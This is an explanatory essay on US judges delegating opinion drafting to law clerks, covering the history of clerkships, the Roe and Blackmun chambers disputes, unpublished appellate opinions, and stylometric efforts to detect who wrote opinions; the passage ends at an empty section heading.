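# Judicial opinions drafted by law clerks, and explanations given by someone other than the decider

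## Judges, law clerks and the reasons in an opinion

Many judges in the United States leave the first draft of an opinion, and sometimes nearly all of the text, to a law clerk. Law clerks are lawyers, usually recent graduates, who work for one judge, often for a year. After the judge decides who wins, the clerk writes out the reasons, and the judge edits the draft, heavily or lightly, and publishes it under the judge's own name. *Law Clerks* (Dane, 2020), an essay by a law professor who once clerked for Justice William Brennan at the Supreme Court, calls the practice something close to an "open secret". Lawyers know about it, but former clerks rarely claim a draft in public and tend to say that they "worked on" a case.

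The losing party has an interest in who did the reasoning. When a court orders a tenant out of her home, the opinion is usually the only explanation she will get of why she lost, and she will want to know that the judge considered her argument. If a clerk worked out the answer to that argument after the judge had decided the case, the answer came from someone who had no power over the result. An appeal court's interest is more technical, since its judges check the opinion for legal mistakes and defer to a trial judge's findings of fact on the assumption that the trial judge made them.

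Courts follow earlier opinions as precedent, and they often read one opinion in the light of another by the same judge. Dane gives an example from *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the Supreme Court considered whether a business corporation could claim a religious exemption under a federal statute. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, cited a 1987 opinion by Brennan to support distinguishing businesses from non-profit bodies. The majority replied that she had misread Brennan's view of businesses, because he had recognised such rights for them in a 1961 dissent. This argument relies on a strong assumption that the same mind reasoned through both cases, 26 years apart. Yet Dane recalled, in a manuscript written in 2000, that the clerks in Brennan's chambers usually drafted the opinions and Brennan made few changes. That does not settle who drafted the 1961 and 1987 opinions. In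 any case, Dane doubts that courts should read opinions differently because clerks drafted them, since by long convention courts do not look behind the published text.

Alex Kozinski, then a federal appeals judge, took a much harder line in a 2004 letter that Dane quotes. The letter was about the short opinions that appeals courts issue in routine cases and do not treat as precedent. Kozinski wrote that any nuance in their wording most likely did not reflect the views of the three judges who heard the case. He called it a form of fraud to cite them for more than the bare result "as explicated by some law clerk or staff attorney." (A staff attorney works for the court as a whole and often prepares routine cases.) He did not extend the charge to the longer, signed opinions that courts treat as precedent, though clerks draft many of those too.

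### What an opinion is for

A judgment is the ruling that determines who wins and what the court orders. An opinion is the set of written reasons that the court publishes with the judgment. Officials enforce the judgment whether or not there is an opinion, and in many minor matters there is none. Judges can agree on a judgment but disagree about the reasons. One of them may then write a concurring opinion, giving separate reasons for the same result.

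A judge can easily keep control of the judgment while handing over much of the opinion to clerks. Much of the unease about clerks concerns this arrangement, and would remain even if nobody suspected them of deciding cases. Dane discusses two book-length histories of Supreme Court clerks, one by Artemus Ward and David Weiden and the other by Todd Peppers. All three writers worry about delegated drafting even where the justices cast their own votes.

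How much it matters that a clerk drafted an opinion depends on what the opinion is for. The parties learn from it why they won or lost, which helps the loser accept the ruling or decide whether to appeal. It also makes review easier. An American appeal court formally reviews the judgment, and can uphold a correct result that the judge below reached on a mistaken ground, but without an opinion it has to guess where a mistake might lie. A careful clerk can serve both purposes, because a clear and legally accurate text is useful to the parties and the appeal court regardless of who drafted it.

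Opinions also guide later cases, where the ground for a ruling matters more than the result. Suppose a court rules for a tenant because her landlord's notice to leave arrived late. Other tenants with late notices can now rely on that ruling. If the court had ruled for her because the flat was unfit to live in, the judgment would be the same, but the ruling would help tenants in unfit flats instead. Whoever chooses the ground therefore has some power over the law, even if they have no say in who wins.

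The remaining purpose is to constrain the judge. A judge who must give reasons in public, and be held to them in the next case, is less free to follow a hunch or a dislike. Sometimes trying to write the reasons down exposes a flaw in them, and the judge changes the result. Delegation threatens this purpose most directly, because the discipline of writing falls first on the person who writes. A judge may still feel much of that discipline when testing a clerk's draft closely, but will feel little when signing after a quick read.

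### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

The word "reason" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A justifying reason is a consideration that supports a decision, whether or not it influenced the person who decided. A causal explanation describes what produced the decision.

In the tenant's case, the landlord contradicts himself at the hearing, the judge stops believing him, and she decides that afternoon to rule for the tenant. A week later, while drafting the opinion, her clerk notices that the landlord served his notice two days late, which makes it void under local law. The opinion rests on the late notice, which is a good justifying reason that an appeal court could check against the calendar. The causal explanation for the ruling is the landlord's poor performance as a witness. Every sentence of the opinion may be true, but a reader who took it for a report of the judge's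 thinking would be mistaken, and would probably expect the landlord to have won if he had served his notice on time.

A judge may reach a decision in one way and justify it in another. The justification may still be perfectly sound.

The late notice in this example is also a post hoc reason, meaning one that somebody first produced after the decision. Judges who write every word themselves produce post hoc reasons too, so the clerk did not create the gap between the decision and the reasons given for it. But when a judge works alone, the judge has at least considered the reasons in the opinion. When a clerk drafts it, the reasons may have come from the clerk, and the judge may never have considered them.

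Legal scholars disagree about how far an opinion is supposed to record the judge's thinking. Dane describes two extreme positions and places the truth somewhere between them. On the first, only the result matters and the opinion is an ornament. On the second, the opinion is the judge's reasoning, down to each turn of phrase. Dane allows that opinions may often justify or reconstruct reasoning that took place elsewhere. It seems stranger for someone else to write the opinion the closer one is to the second view.

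### How judges came to have clerks

The American clerkship began with Horace Gray, chief justice of the highest court of Massachusetts. According to the Social Law Library's *Law Clerk History*, Gray was writing almost a quarter of that court's opinions while also presiding over trials, and in 1875 he asked his half-brother, a Harvard professor, to recommend a top graduate for a one-year post. Gray called the young man his "secretary". Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, was one of the first to hold the job.

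Gray joined the Supreme Court in 1882 and continued the practice there, at first paying the clerks himself. Drafting seems to have been part of the job from the start. *The Hiring, Utilization, and Influence of Law Clerks* (Oldfather and Peppers, 2015) reports that Gray's clerks in Washington debated cases with him before argument, did legal research and prepared first drafts of opinions. But drafting by clerks did not spread evenly. A clerk for Justice Harlan Stone in the 1926 term insisted almost sixty years later that nobody had ever asked him to draft an opinion as such.

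In 1886 Congress paid for a stenographer for each justice, and most justices used the money for that purpose, hiring someone to take dictation, type and run some personal errands. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who took Gray's seat, continued the practice of hiring Harvard law graduates. Congress did not fund legally trained assistants until 1919, when it named them "law clerks" to distinguish them from the stenographers, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Court Officers and Staff* recounts. Histories therefore differ on whether the institution began in 1882, 1886 or 1919. The use of clerks as stenographers lasted until about 1940, by which time Brandeis and Felix Frankfurter had made it normal for a justice to employ a recent graduate for legal research.

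The lower federal courts began to follow in 1930, when Congress paid for one clerk for each judge on the circuit courts of appeals, although some members of the Judicial Conference, the judges' own policy-making body, thought such help unnecessary. District judges, who run trials, got the same right in 1936, but only if the senior judge of their circuit certified the need, and the whole country was limited to 35 of these clerks in the first year. A 1941 statute tightened the limit to three clerks for all the district judges of a circuit, according to a history from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, and Congress loosened it in 1948. The certificate requirement ended in 1959. From then on, budgets limited the number of clerks, which rose with caseloads for the rest of the century.

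Each of the nine justices now normally has four clerks. George, Gulati and Yoon (2026), in *The Feeder Frenzy*, put the usual total at 36 a year. The number varies, partly because retired justices may also hire. David Lat, a legal commentator who tracks the appointments, counted 42 clerks for the term that began in October 2020 and 38 for the one that began in October 2025. For the federal courts of appeals, George, Yoon and Gulati (2023), in *Some Are More Equal Than Others*, estimated more than 800 clerkships a year against 179 authorised judgeships. That is roughly four and a half clerkships per seat, though some go to senior judges, who have partly retired but still hear cases. Some judges prefer "career" clerks, whom they expect to keep for more than four years.

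Law clerks are closely involved in judges' work. *Law Clerk Selection and Diversity*, a study based on interviews with fifty federal appeals judges, describes judges as working largely alone except for their own staff. Ward and Weiden concluded in 2006 that a Supreme Court justice's role had become largely voting and editing, while clerks supplied the "raw material" of the opinions. They drew on questionnaires from 160 former clerks, interviews and justices' papers, according to The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court*. Former clerks may well overstate their own part, but they clearly did more than the typist of 1886.

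### "We do our own work"

Brandeis, asked why people respected the Supreme Court, supposedly replied, "Because we do our own work." The remark appears constantly in writing about clerks, but the evidence that he said it is a little weak. Dane, who reports it with a "purportedly", takes it from a lecture that Chief Justice William Rehnquist gave in Mexico in 2001, sixty years after Brandeis died. If Brandeis did say it, he can hardly have meant that justices worked without help, since he had been Gray's assistant as a young man and employed clerks of his own. Rehnquist had himself clerked at the Court, and a few years later, in 1957, he published a magazine article complaining that liberal clerks had too much influence there.

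The remark has lasted as an ideal. Lawyers still admire Justice John Paul Stevens for generally writing his own first drafts, and Dane recalls a senior English judge who was proud that she and her colleagues "do their own work".

People don't expect other officials to do their own writing. Alexander Hamilton drafted George Washington's farewell address, and presidential speechwriters now publish memoirs about the job. Members of Congress rarely draft the statutes they vote for. Dane offers two explanations for why judges seem different. First, a legislator may have no legal training and need a specialist to draft a law, whereas a judge is a lawyer, like the clerk, and can't claim to lack the skill. Second, people think of legislators as exercising political will but of judges as reasoning, which makes it awkward for someone else to do the reasoning. Dane concedes that the second contrast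 is too neat, because legislators also reason and opinions are partly after-the-fact justification. It still explains much of the discomfort, because members of Congress can vote without explaining themselves, but a judge who rules against someone is generally supposed to have reasons and to be able to call them his or her own.

The decider, whose choice settles the case, may be a different person from the explainer, who produces the stated reasons. For those reasons to count as the judge's own, it might be enough that the judge agrees with the clerk's draft, or the judge might have to read it closely, or to have held the reasons before the clerk began to write. Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people face a version of the same problem. When a bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why, the answer may come from a second system built to describe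 how the model behaves, or from an employee who writes a letter after looking at the file. Like the clerk, neither of these explainers made the decision. But a judge can read the clerk's draft, object to it and refuse to sign, while a model that only scores loan applications is never given the explanation that the bank sends out.

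## How a vote becomes a written opinion

The clerk, the lawyers, and other judges whose votes the author needs may all have shaped the reasons in a draft before a judge decides whether to sign it. *Roe v. Wade* (1973), in which the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion, is an unusually well-documented example because Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, kept his clerks' memoranda. The Library of Congress opened Blackmun's papers in 2004, and the historian Garrow (2005) used the memoranda to trace the case in *The Brains Behind Blackmun*.

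### From memorandum to publication

Work on an appeal usually begins with a clerk, who reads the lawyers' written arguments and writes a memorandum on the issues, often recommending a result. The clerk can add an argument that neither side made, or dismiss a side's argument in a sentence. The judge can reconsider any point by going back to the lawyers' papers, but may easily overlook an argument that the memorandum leaves out. In *Roe*, the clerk John Rich wrote a long memorandum summarising the issues. Blackmun already had views on the subject. In January 1971, before the Court heard an earlier abortion case, he wrote in a note to himself that he "would not be offended" by extending the constitutional right of privacy to abortion.

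Lawyers first argued *Roe* in December 1971. At argument, lawyers can still press or concede a point when a judge questions them. The justices then met in private, without their clerks, to discuss the case and vote. This kind of vote provisionally decides who wins, but the judges on the winning side may have different reasons and may not have worked them out. At the Supreme Court, the chief justice then chooses who writes the opinion if he or she is in the majority. Otherwise, the longest-serving justice in the majority chooses. Chief Justice Warren Burger assigned Blackmun both *Roe*, which concerned a Texas law, and *Doe v. Bolton*, a companion case from Georgia. The choice matters because the author picks the legal ground for the first draft, and everyone else works from that text.

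The author next tells a clerk what to write. The instructions may cover each step of the argument, or little more than the result, leaving the clerk to find the legal grounds for it. Todd Peppers, whom Dane quotes, points out that a party can often win either on a narrow question of jurisdiction (whether the court may hear the case at all) or under a complicated legal test. In many cases, Peppers says, the clerk chooses which to use.

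By mid-May 1972 *Roe* had a first draft, on which Rich gave Blackmun 13 pages of proposed changes, and another clerk, George Frampton, had drafted *Doe*. The Court then scheduled both cases for reargument so that two new justices could take part. That summer Blackmun researched the medical side of abortion at the Mayo Clinic library in Minnesota, while Rich and Frampton revised the drafts. On August 11 Frampton sent him versions that added a limit on the right to abortion, starting at viability, the stage at which the fetus can survive outside the womb. "I have chosen" this point, Frampton explained, because doctors attached importance to it and because it fitted the state's interest as he had described it. He also apologised for running out of time to write a proper section on privacy, the constitutional basis of the ruling. The earlier draft had given it little more than one sentence and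 a string of citations.

A judge can strike out anything in a clerk's draft, and colleagues can ask for changes once the author circulates it. After the second argument, in October 1972, Justice Lewis Powell also recommended viability as the dividing line. Blackmun's new clerk, Randall Bezanson, pointed out that the state could then do nothing before viability to make the operation safer, although the medical risks grew as the pregnancy advanced. He argued that the state's interests in the patient's health and in the life of the fetus became strong enough to justify regulation at different times. Blackmun adopted his recommendations in a letter to Powell on December 4. A week later Powell passed Blackmun a note on the bench, promising to join the opinion and leaving the viability question to him. The opinion the Court published on January 22, 1973 let states regulate abortion to protect the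 woman's health after about the third month and forbid most abortions after viability.

Garrow credits Frampton and Bezanson with much of the substance and language of *Roe*. The political scientist Kobylka (2005), who was then finishing a biography of Blackmun, replied that the pressure to move the line had come from the other justices. Both can be right, since a colleague may press for a change, a clerk may work out the argument for it, and the author may accept the result. Blackmun held the broad view that privacy covered abortion before any clerk began drafting the opinion. But the detailed rule, which lower courts had to apply, seems to have taken shape during drafting, with contributions from several people.

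Colleagues have this influence because an opinion needs a majority to become the opinion of the court. They can demand a change in return for their votes, write separately, or, as sometimes happens, accept reasons they dislike. When Justice Anthony Kennedy circulated a draft in *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), a case about prayer at a school graduation, one of Blackmun's clerks told Blackmun that some sentences were "very troubling". She reluctantly advised him to join it anyway because it was probably the only version that could win a majority. A justice who joins an opinion on those terms puts his name to reasons he would not have given himself, and this would happen even if every justice wrote without clerks.

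The result can change at this stage too. In another 1992 case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, five justices appeared to have voted to uphold Pennsylvania's abortion restrictions, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist circulated a majority draft on May 27. Three days later Kennedy told Blackmun that he and two others had been secretly preparing an opinion to preserve the core of *Roe*. Rehnquist lost his majority on that question.

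The federal appeals courts below the Supreme Court usually sit in panels of three and follow much the same process for their published opinions. Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit described it to a congressional subcommittee in 2002, in testimony that a law clerk later attached to a letter of her own (Paul, 2004). Writing an opinion could take months, and 70 or 80 drafts were not unusual in his chambers. The author often found new issues while drafting and sometimes had to start over. Even after publication, judges outside the panel could object, and the panel could amend its opinion or face a vote to rehear the case before a larger bench. In 1999, Ninth Circuit judges called for 44 such votes and won 21.

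### Judges who write and judges who edit

How judges and clerks divide the work varies widely among chambers. Dane reports that in some chambers clerks draft all or most of the opinions, while in others they only do research, discuss the case with the judge, and polish or add footnotes to the judge's draft. The division can also shift over a judge's career, or during a clerk's year as the judge comes to trust the clerk.

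Justice Stevens reportedly wrote his own first drafts, leaving his clerks to improve or challenge reasons he had already put on paper. Judge Frank Easterbrook, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, reportedly lets each clerk draft one opinion, and researchers have used his work to test statistical methods of detecting authorship. William Brennan left much more of the drafting to his clerks. Dane recalled in a manuscript that clerks usually wrote the drafts and Brennan made few changes, but that the justice always made clear he was in charge. Dane left the passage out of his published memoir and printed it only in 2020.

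Milton Shadur, a trial judge in Chicago, was unusually open about his clerks' drafting. Nearly all the known cases in which an American judge thanked a clerk by name for drafting an opinion are his, though they make up a tiny fraction of the roughly 11,000 opinions he issued in 37 years. In 1997 he thanked a clerk for having "identified and addressed" difficult points about prisoners' challenges to their detention, so the clerk had evidently found some of the issues as well as drafting the text. But Shadur also insisted that he reworked every clerk's draft "sentence by sentence (indeed, word by word)" and read every authority it cited. His own account is the only evidence for this, and it would have required a great deal of reading at around 300 opinions a year. If he did work that way, he had at least tested each reason before publishing it, including those a clerk had thought of first.

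### The dispute over Blackmun's chambers

Drawing on the Blackmun papers, Garrow wrote that Blackmun gave his clerks more control than any of the 15 other justices from the previous half-century whose papers were open gave theirs. He called what happened in Blackmun's chambers, especially after 1990, "a scandalous abdication of judicial responsibility." But he found no evidence that a clerk had ever determined or altered one of Blackmun's votes.

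His best-known example is Blackmun's dissent in *Callins v. Collins* (1994), which renounced the death penalty. In the summer of 1993 a clerk, Andrew Schapiro, argued in a memorandum to Blackmun that it was time to give up on a constitutional death penalty. Blackmun noted on it that an incoming clerk, Michelle Alexander, would expand it "& see what she comes up with." In late October she delivered a dissent written for one prisoner's case but easy to adapt to any other. She told him that there were numerous possible approaches, that she and her fellow clerks thought this one the most persuasive, and that she had tried to write in his "voice." In two later notes she said she would love to hear his thoughts. Blackmun issued the dissent in February. In it he famously declared that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death," a phrase close to one in Schapiro's memorandum, where Schapiro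 had dismissed efforts to "fine-tune the machinery of death."

*Blackmun Clerks Had Too Much Power, Says Historian* (Mauro, 2005) collected former clerks' replies to Garrow. Harold Koh, who had recorded a long oral history with Blackmun, said the justice gave his directions in conversation and the clerks answered in writing, so the files held only one side of the exchange. Schapiro said he based everything he drafted on what Blackmun had said at their daily breakfasts, after the justices' conferences and in earlier opinions. Bezanson thought Garrow had mistaken the clerks' candour for control, since Blackmun wanted them to state their views clearly. Garrow answered that he had wanted to put the documentary record before the public "without people doing a lot of backing and filling."

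Some of those who disagreed with Garrow had not worked for Blackmun. Kobylka accepted that the justice relied more on his clerks towards the end, but distinguished relying on them to carry out his wishes from handing them his job. He pointed out that Blackmun kept taking meticulous notes on oral arguments and conferences, which would be odd for a judge who had stopped doing the work. *More on Blackmun and His Clerks* (2005) reports a different impression from Garrow's, formed by reading most of the same memoranda for a book on *Roe*. In *A Different Take on Blackmun and His Clerks* (2005), a law blogger tentatively called Garrow's article unfair and thought the evidence he printed did not make his case.

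The *Callins* memoranda contain evidence for both sides. Schapiro began his by reminding Blackmun that he had voiced frustration with the Court's death-penalty cases and suggested that the penalty itself might be invalid. This supports Schapiro's claim that the conclusion came from the justice. But Alexander's note indicates that the clerks chose among several ways of arguing for it. Blackmun may have discussed that choice with them over breakfast, but nobody wrote down any such conversation.

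The defence based on unrecorded conversations works less well for *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), because the awkward evidence comes from Blackmun himself. The Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy. Blackmun's dissent, which his clerk Pamela Karlan took the lead in preparing, relied on the same right of privacy as *Roe*. When Koh asked in 1995 whether his position in *Roe* had led him to the dissent, Blackmun replied, "Never thought about that one, but maybe they go together." He was in his mid-eighties and talking about a case nine years old, so he may have forgotten. Yet he called the dissent his best opinion. He plainly agreed with it, but it is much less clear that he had worked through its central argument.

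### Routine appeals and staff attorneys

Most appeals get far less attention than any of these cases. *The Citation of Unpublished Opinions in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Schiltz, 2005) reports that federal appeals courts decided 27,438 cases on their merits in 2004, and that more than 81% of those decisions came with an "unpublished" opinion. These opinions are short and non-precedential, and courts issue them in routine cases. Despite the name, anyone can read them online.

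Many of these cases skip oral argument, and a staff attorney may write the draft. Wasby notes in *Clerking for an Appellate Judge* that staff attorneys tend to stay longer than law clerks but do not belong to any one judge's chambers. A staff attorney may therefore know the law in a routine field very well but have little idea how any particular judge would word the point.

Schiltz described what judges and lawyers said about the drafting of unpublished opinions when they opposed Rule 32.1, a proposed national rule that would let lawyers cite those opinions in any federal appeals court. They said a clerk or staff attorney often just converts the memorandum prepared for the judges into an opinion, and the panel may spend as little as five minutes on it. Judges check that the result is right but don't care much about the wording, so the text may not accurately express the views of any of them.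 Appeals judge Barry Silverman wrote that the result mattered, not "the precise language of the disposition or even its reasoning."

Kozinski's 2004 letter, with its charge of fraud, was part of this campaign. He argued that lawyers were already free to copy good reasoning from an unpublished opinion without citing it, so a lawyer who wanted to cite the opinion wanted the added weight of three judges who had supposedly endorsed that reasoning. Another appeals judge, Aldisert (2004), agreed and added that these opinions give so few facts that a later court cannot tell whether its own case is similar.

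The opponents had an interest in describing the drafting as hasty, since they feared that allowing citation would force them to spend more time on it. Still, Kozinski's figures make the description believable. In 1999 each active judge on his court was responsible for about 20 published opinions and 130 unpublished ones, and had to review another 40 published and 260 unpublished opinions written by colleagues. He maintained in 2002 that judges gave the cases proper attention and saved time only on the write-up. When his court asked judges, lawyers and academics for examples of unpublished rulings that conflicted with other decisions, it received six responses, none of which identified a conflict.

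That offers some reassurance about results, but not about reasons. The losing party in a routine appeal receives a page or two explaining why she lost, and several judges who sign such opinions have said they don't stand behind the reasoning. Despite opponents' objections, Rule 32.1, which took effect on December 1, 2006 (Gant 2006), allows lawyers to cite these opinions, but it does not specify how much weight courts should give them.

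### Courts with a permanent drafting staff

Elsewhere, judges' assistants may be more senior than American clerks and less attached to any one judge. At Japan's Supreme Court, they are mid-career judges who serve for several years and work for the court as a whole. They have their own hierarchy and often deliberate together before presenting their views to the justices. David Law, whose research Dane cites, found them more influential and more independent of the justices than their American or Canadian counterparts. The European Court of Human Rights also pools its legal assistants, who work with different judges. Pooling can keep a court's opinions consistent, but it gives assistants less chance to learn how any one judge reasons.

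The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, surveyed practice in member states for its Opinion No. 22, *The Role of Judicial Assistants* (2019). Assistants helped to draft judgments in many countries, but Andorra, Ireland and the United Kingdom did not allow this. The CCJE accepted both approaches, provided that judges "command the law and facts" well enough for decisions to remain fully theirs, and that a draft builds on the judge's own decision in every aspect of the case. This is stricter than requiring the judge to agree with a draft, and few of the unpublished opinions that Schiltz's commentators described would meet the standard.

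The CCJE also considered whether the judge should form a view before the assistant starts to write. If the assistant goes first, the draft or a memorandum recommending a result may steer the judge's thinking, which psychologists call anchoring. But if the judge forms a preliminary view and then hands over the drafting, the judge may never learn enough about the case to discover that the first impression was wrong. The CCJE offered no measurements of either effect and found that very few states collected data even on how useful assistants were.

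Its main remedy was close supervision. It also recommended published guidance on which tasks judges may delegate, and asked states to consider letting the parties challenge an assistant's involvement, for example because of a conflict of interest. The parties could do so only if they knew which assistant had worked on their case, which American judges rarely tell them.

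## Measuring who wrote the text

Researchers have tried to identify who drafted an opinion from its text, mainly by using stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Its best-known success came in 1964, when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the *Federalist Papers*, anonymous essays from the 1780s supporting the US Constitution. They concluded that James Madison, not Alexander Hamilton, had probably written the essays that historians disputed.

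### Why small words identify a writer

Stylometry relies heavily on function words, such as "the", "which" and "with", because writers need them on every subject and choose among them mostly by habit. Unusual nouns are a poor guide to authorship because they depend on the subject. An opinion about the sale of a racehorse will mention stallions and foals whoever writes it. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, found that Justice Anthony Kennedy used "now" more than twice as often as Justice Antonin Scalia, and "such" less than half as often. Few readers would notice these differences, and the constitutional scholars whom Rosenthal and Yoon consulted thought they could not recognise a justice by style alone.

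Rosenthal, a statistician, and Yoon, a law professor, mainly wanted to know how much each justice relied on clerks. They reasoned that the more people there are writing a justice's opinions, the more the style should vary from one opinion to the next. The style should also shift between years, because new clerks arrive each year. For their word list, they took Mosteller and Wallace's 70 function words and dropped seven that are rare in the Court's opinions, such as "upon", leaving 63.

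### A score for uneven style

The calculation compares each count with the one to expect if the justice used the word at the same rate everywhere:

expected count = words in the opinion × (the justice's total uses of the word ÷ total words in all the justice's opinions)

Suppose a justice uses "which" five times per thousand words overall. A 4,000-word opinion should then contain it about 20 times. If it appears 30 times, the gap is 10, and the opinion adds 10² ÷ 20 = 5 to a running total called chi-squared:

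χ² = sum of (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

The sum covers all of the justice's opinions and 64 categories, namely the 63 function words and one category for every other word. If the counts varied only by chance, χ² would average 63 × (K − 1), where K is the number of opinions. Dividing by that average gives the variability score:

V = χ² ÷ [63 × (K − 1)]

A score of 1 means that the counts vary no more than they would by chance. When Rosenthal and Yoon tried the formula on randomly generated text, it gave 1.005. Real judges score much higher. Justice Stephen Breyer's 125 majority opinions produced a χ² of about 23,905, compared with the 7,812 expected on average by chance, so his score, V, is 3.06.

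In *Judicial Ghostwriting* (2011), Rosenthal and Yoon applied the formula to signed majority opinions from the Court's whole history. O'Connor, Kennedy, Byron White and Blackmun scored highest among justices since 1900, and Clarence Thomas tied with Blackmun. Holmes, who wrote his opinions in longhand, had the lowest score of all at 1.78. For comparison, Rosenthal and Yoon also included Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two appeals judges known for doing their own writing.

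| Judge | Who reportedly did most of the drafting | Average words per opinion | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandra Day O'Connor | Little on record | 4,878 | 3.85 |
| Anthony Kennedy | Clerks | 5,061 | 3.73 |
| Harry Blackmun | Clerks | 4,353 | 3.70 |
| Thurgood Marshall | Clerks | 3,520 | 3.33 |
| John Paul Stevens | The justice | 4,231 | 3.30 |
| William Brennan | Clerks | 3,594 | 3.23 |
| Antonin Scalia | The justice | 4,317 | 3.08 |
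| William Rehnquist | Clerks | 3,458 | 3.01 |
| Richard Posner | The judge | 2,714 | 2.60 |
| William Douglas | The justice | 2,069 | 2.53 |
| Frank Easterbrook | The judge | 2,400 | 2.42 |

The top and bottom of the table fit the judges' reputations fairly well, but the middle does not. Rehnquist confirmed that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost all cases, yet he scores below Scalia and well below Stevens, who both reputedly wrote their own.

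Scores for the Court as a whole rose over the twentieth century. They averaged 2.59 under Chief Justice William Howard Taft in the 1920s, 2.92 under Earl Warren (1953–69), 3.38 under Warren Burger and 3.59 in the first years under John Roberts. Most of the rise came after 1950, when clerks were taking on more of the drafting. Among individual justices, Brennan's score rose from 2.46 in his first five years to 3.63 in his last five, while David Souter's fell from 3.69 to 3.11. Rosenthal and Yoon found no general increase in variability after age 65, although one might expect an increase if older justices delegated more.

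They also tested whether V rises when more people contribute to a text. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* scored 1.80 and *The Communist Manifesto* 1.81, but the two mixed together scored 2.41. The opinions of Scalia, Rehnquist and Breyer scored between 3.13 and 3.31 separately, and mixing them raised the score only to 3.46. *War and Peace*, which had one author, scored 2.68, and adding other books did not raise the score significantly and sometimes lowered it.

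Another problem with V is that it depends on how long the opinions are. Rosenthal and Yoon chose chi-squared partly because simpler measures had this fault. But V is independent of length only if the counts vary purely by chance, and Rosenthal and Yoon showed that no justice's counts do. Suppose a judge uses "which" 10% more often than usual in a particular opinion. In 1,000 words, that means 5.5 uses instead of 5, which adds 0.05 to χ². In 4,000 words, the same unevenness means 22 uses instead of 20, which adds 0.2, or four times as much.

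This matters a great deal for the comparison in the table, because Easterbrook's opinions are about half as long as O'Connor's. A rough correction is to subtract 1, the value that chance alone would produce, and divide the rest by average length. This makes O'Connor and Easterbrook almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.59 per thousand words. The historical rise also disappears, because average opinion length roughly doubled between the 1910s and the 2000s. The correction probably goes too far, because a writer's fluctuations can even out more in a long text. Still, length could also explain why dissents score lower than majority opinions, a result for which Rosenthal and Yoon said they had no intuitive explanation. In one of their datasets, Stevens's dissents were little more than half as long as his majority opinions.

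There is good historical evidence that drafting by clerks grew after 1950. The V scores add rather little to it.

### Telling one justice from another

The same word counts work much better for telling justices apart. For each pair of the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005, Rosenthal and Yoon fitted an equation that turned the 63 word frequencies into a single number, negative for one justice and positive for the other. To test the equation, they left out one opinion at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and checked whether it assigned the missing opinion to the right justice.

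Guessing would be right half the time. The equation was right at least 70% of the time in 68 of the 72 tests (two for each pair, one on each justice's opinions), and more than 90% of the time in 30 of them. Given a choice between Breyer and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it recognised 94% of his opinions and 96% of hers. But it identified only 40% of Thomas's opinions when the alternative was O'Connor.

The equation identifies the chambers that produced an opinion, which doesn't require the justices to have written their own. It was derived from texts published under each justice's name, whoever drafted them. It may be picking up the justice's editing, or the habits that new clerks absorb by reading their predecessors' work.

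### Looking for the clerks

In *Ghostwriters on the court?*, Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman (2002) instead looked for traces of individual clerks in the first drafts that Justices Lewis Powell and Thurgood Marshall circulated to colleagues during the 1985 term. Powell's office procedures called for him and several clerks to work on every opinion, while Marshall reputedly left most of the writing to his clerks. Any traces clerks left should therefore be easier to see in Marshall's drafts.

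The sample contained 71 opinions and nine clerks, according to the summary in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, 2016). Powell's records showed which clerk had worked on which opinion. For Marshall, the researchers assumed that the clerk who wrote the memorandum preparing him for a case also drafted the opinion. They measured eight features of each draft, including word and sentence length, variety of vocabulary and use of footnotes, and calculated how closely drafts by the same clerk resembled one another.

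Individual clerks' styles were recognisable in both sets of drafts and, as expected, clearer in Marshall's. The difference suggests that Powell's method made each clerk's contribution harder to recognise, though the study cannot show how much of this effect came from Powell and how much from the other clerks. The difference barely shows in the V scores for the justices' published opinions, which were 3.22 for Powell and 3.33 for Marshall.

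Wahlbeck and colleagues also found that the clerks' styles were easiest to detect in concurrences and dissents. This is some evidence against the common belief that justices are more likely to write their dissents themselves, though majority opinions may be more formulaic, which would leave clerks less room for personal style.

Carlson and colleagues analyzed all the published opinions from 1792 to 2008. They used the frequencies of 307 function words to build a profile for each justice in each year. They then compared profiles using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

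They reasoned that if four new clerks arrive every year and do much of the writing, a justice's profile should change from year to year. So they compared each year of a justice's writing with the rest of that justice's work, and found that justices had become less consistent over the twentieth century. Among the 65 justices who served after clerks first appeared in the 1880s, those with more clerks per year were less consistent, even after adjusting for the trend over time and for how much each justice wrote. The association held only until about 1940, perhaps because clerks were by then established in every chambers and one more made little difference.

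Carlson and colleagues also compared each opinion with everything else the Court published in the same year, and found that the Court's writing had become more uniform. They suggest that clerks explain both this trend and the decline in consistency within each justice's own writing, because clerks are recent graduates who write much like one another and are replaced together.

This is plausible, but they concede that they cannot fully separate the effect of clerks from that of other changes over the same century. Longer opinions, for example, would also make the Court look more uniform, because word frequencies fluctuate less by chance in a long text than in a short one. When they used the data to estimate the year in which the uniformity trend shifted, they got 1926. That is close to when clerks began doing legal work, but well before most justices had clerks write their first drafts.

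Other attempts gave weaker results. Carlson and colleagues report that in 2005 Choi and Gulati ran file-compression software on opinions by 98 appeals judges, reasoning that texts by a single writer contain more repeated patterns and so compress better. The compression rankings did not put Posner and Easterbrook near the top for consistency, although simpler measures, such as how often judges cited their own opinions, came closer.

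In an unpublished paper from 2014, Ian Sulam compared opinions with memoranda the clerks had written and with the justices' earlier writing. Nearly every opinion matched the justice's writing more closely. But the test was biased towards the justices, because their samples included opinions from the previous term, which clerks may have drafted, and because the memoranda were a different kind of document from an opinion.

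### The judge who revealed the answers

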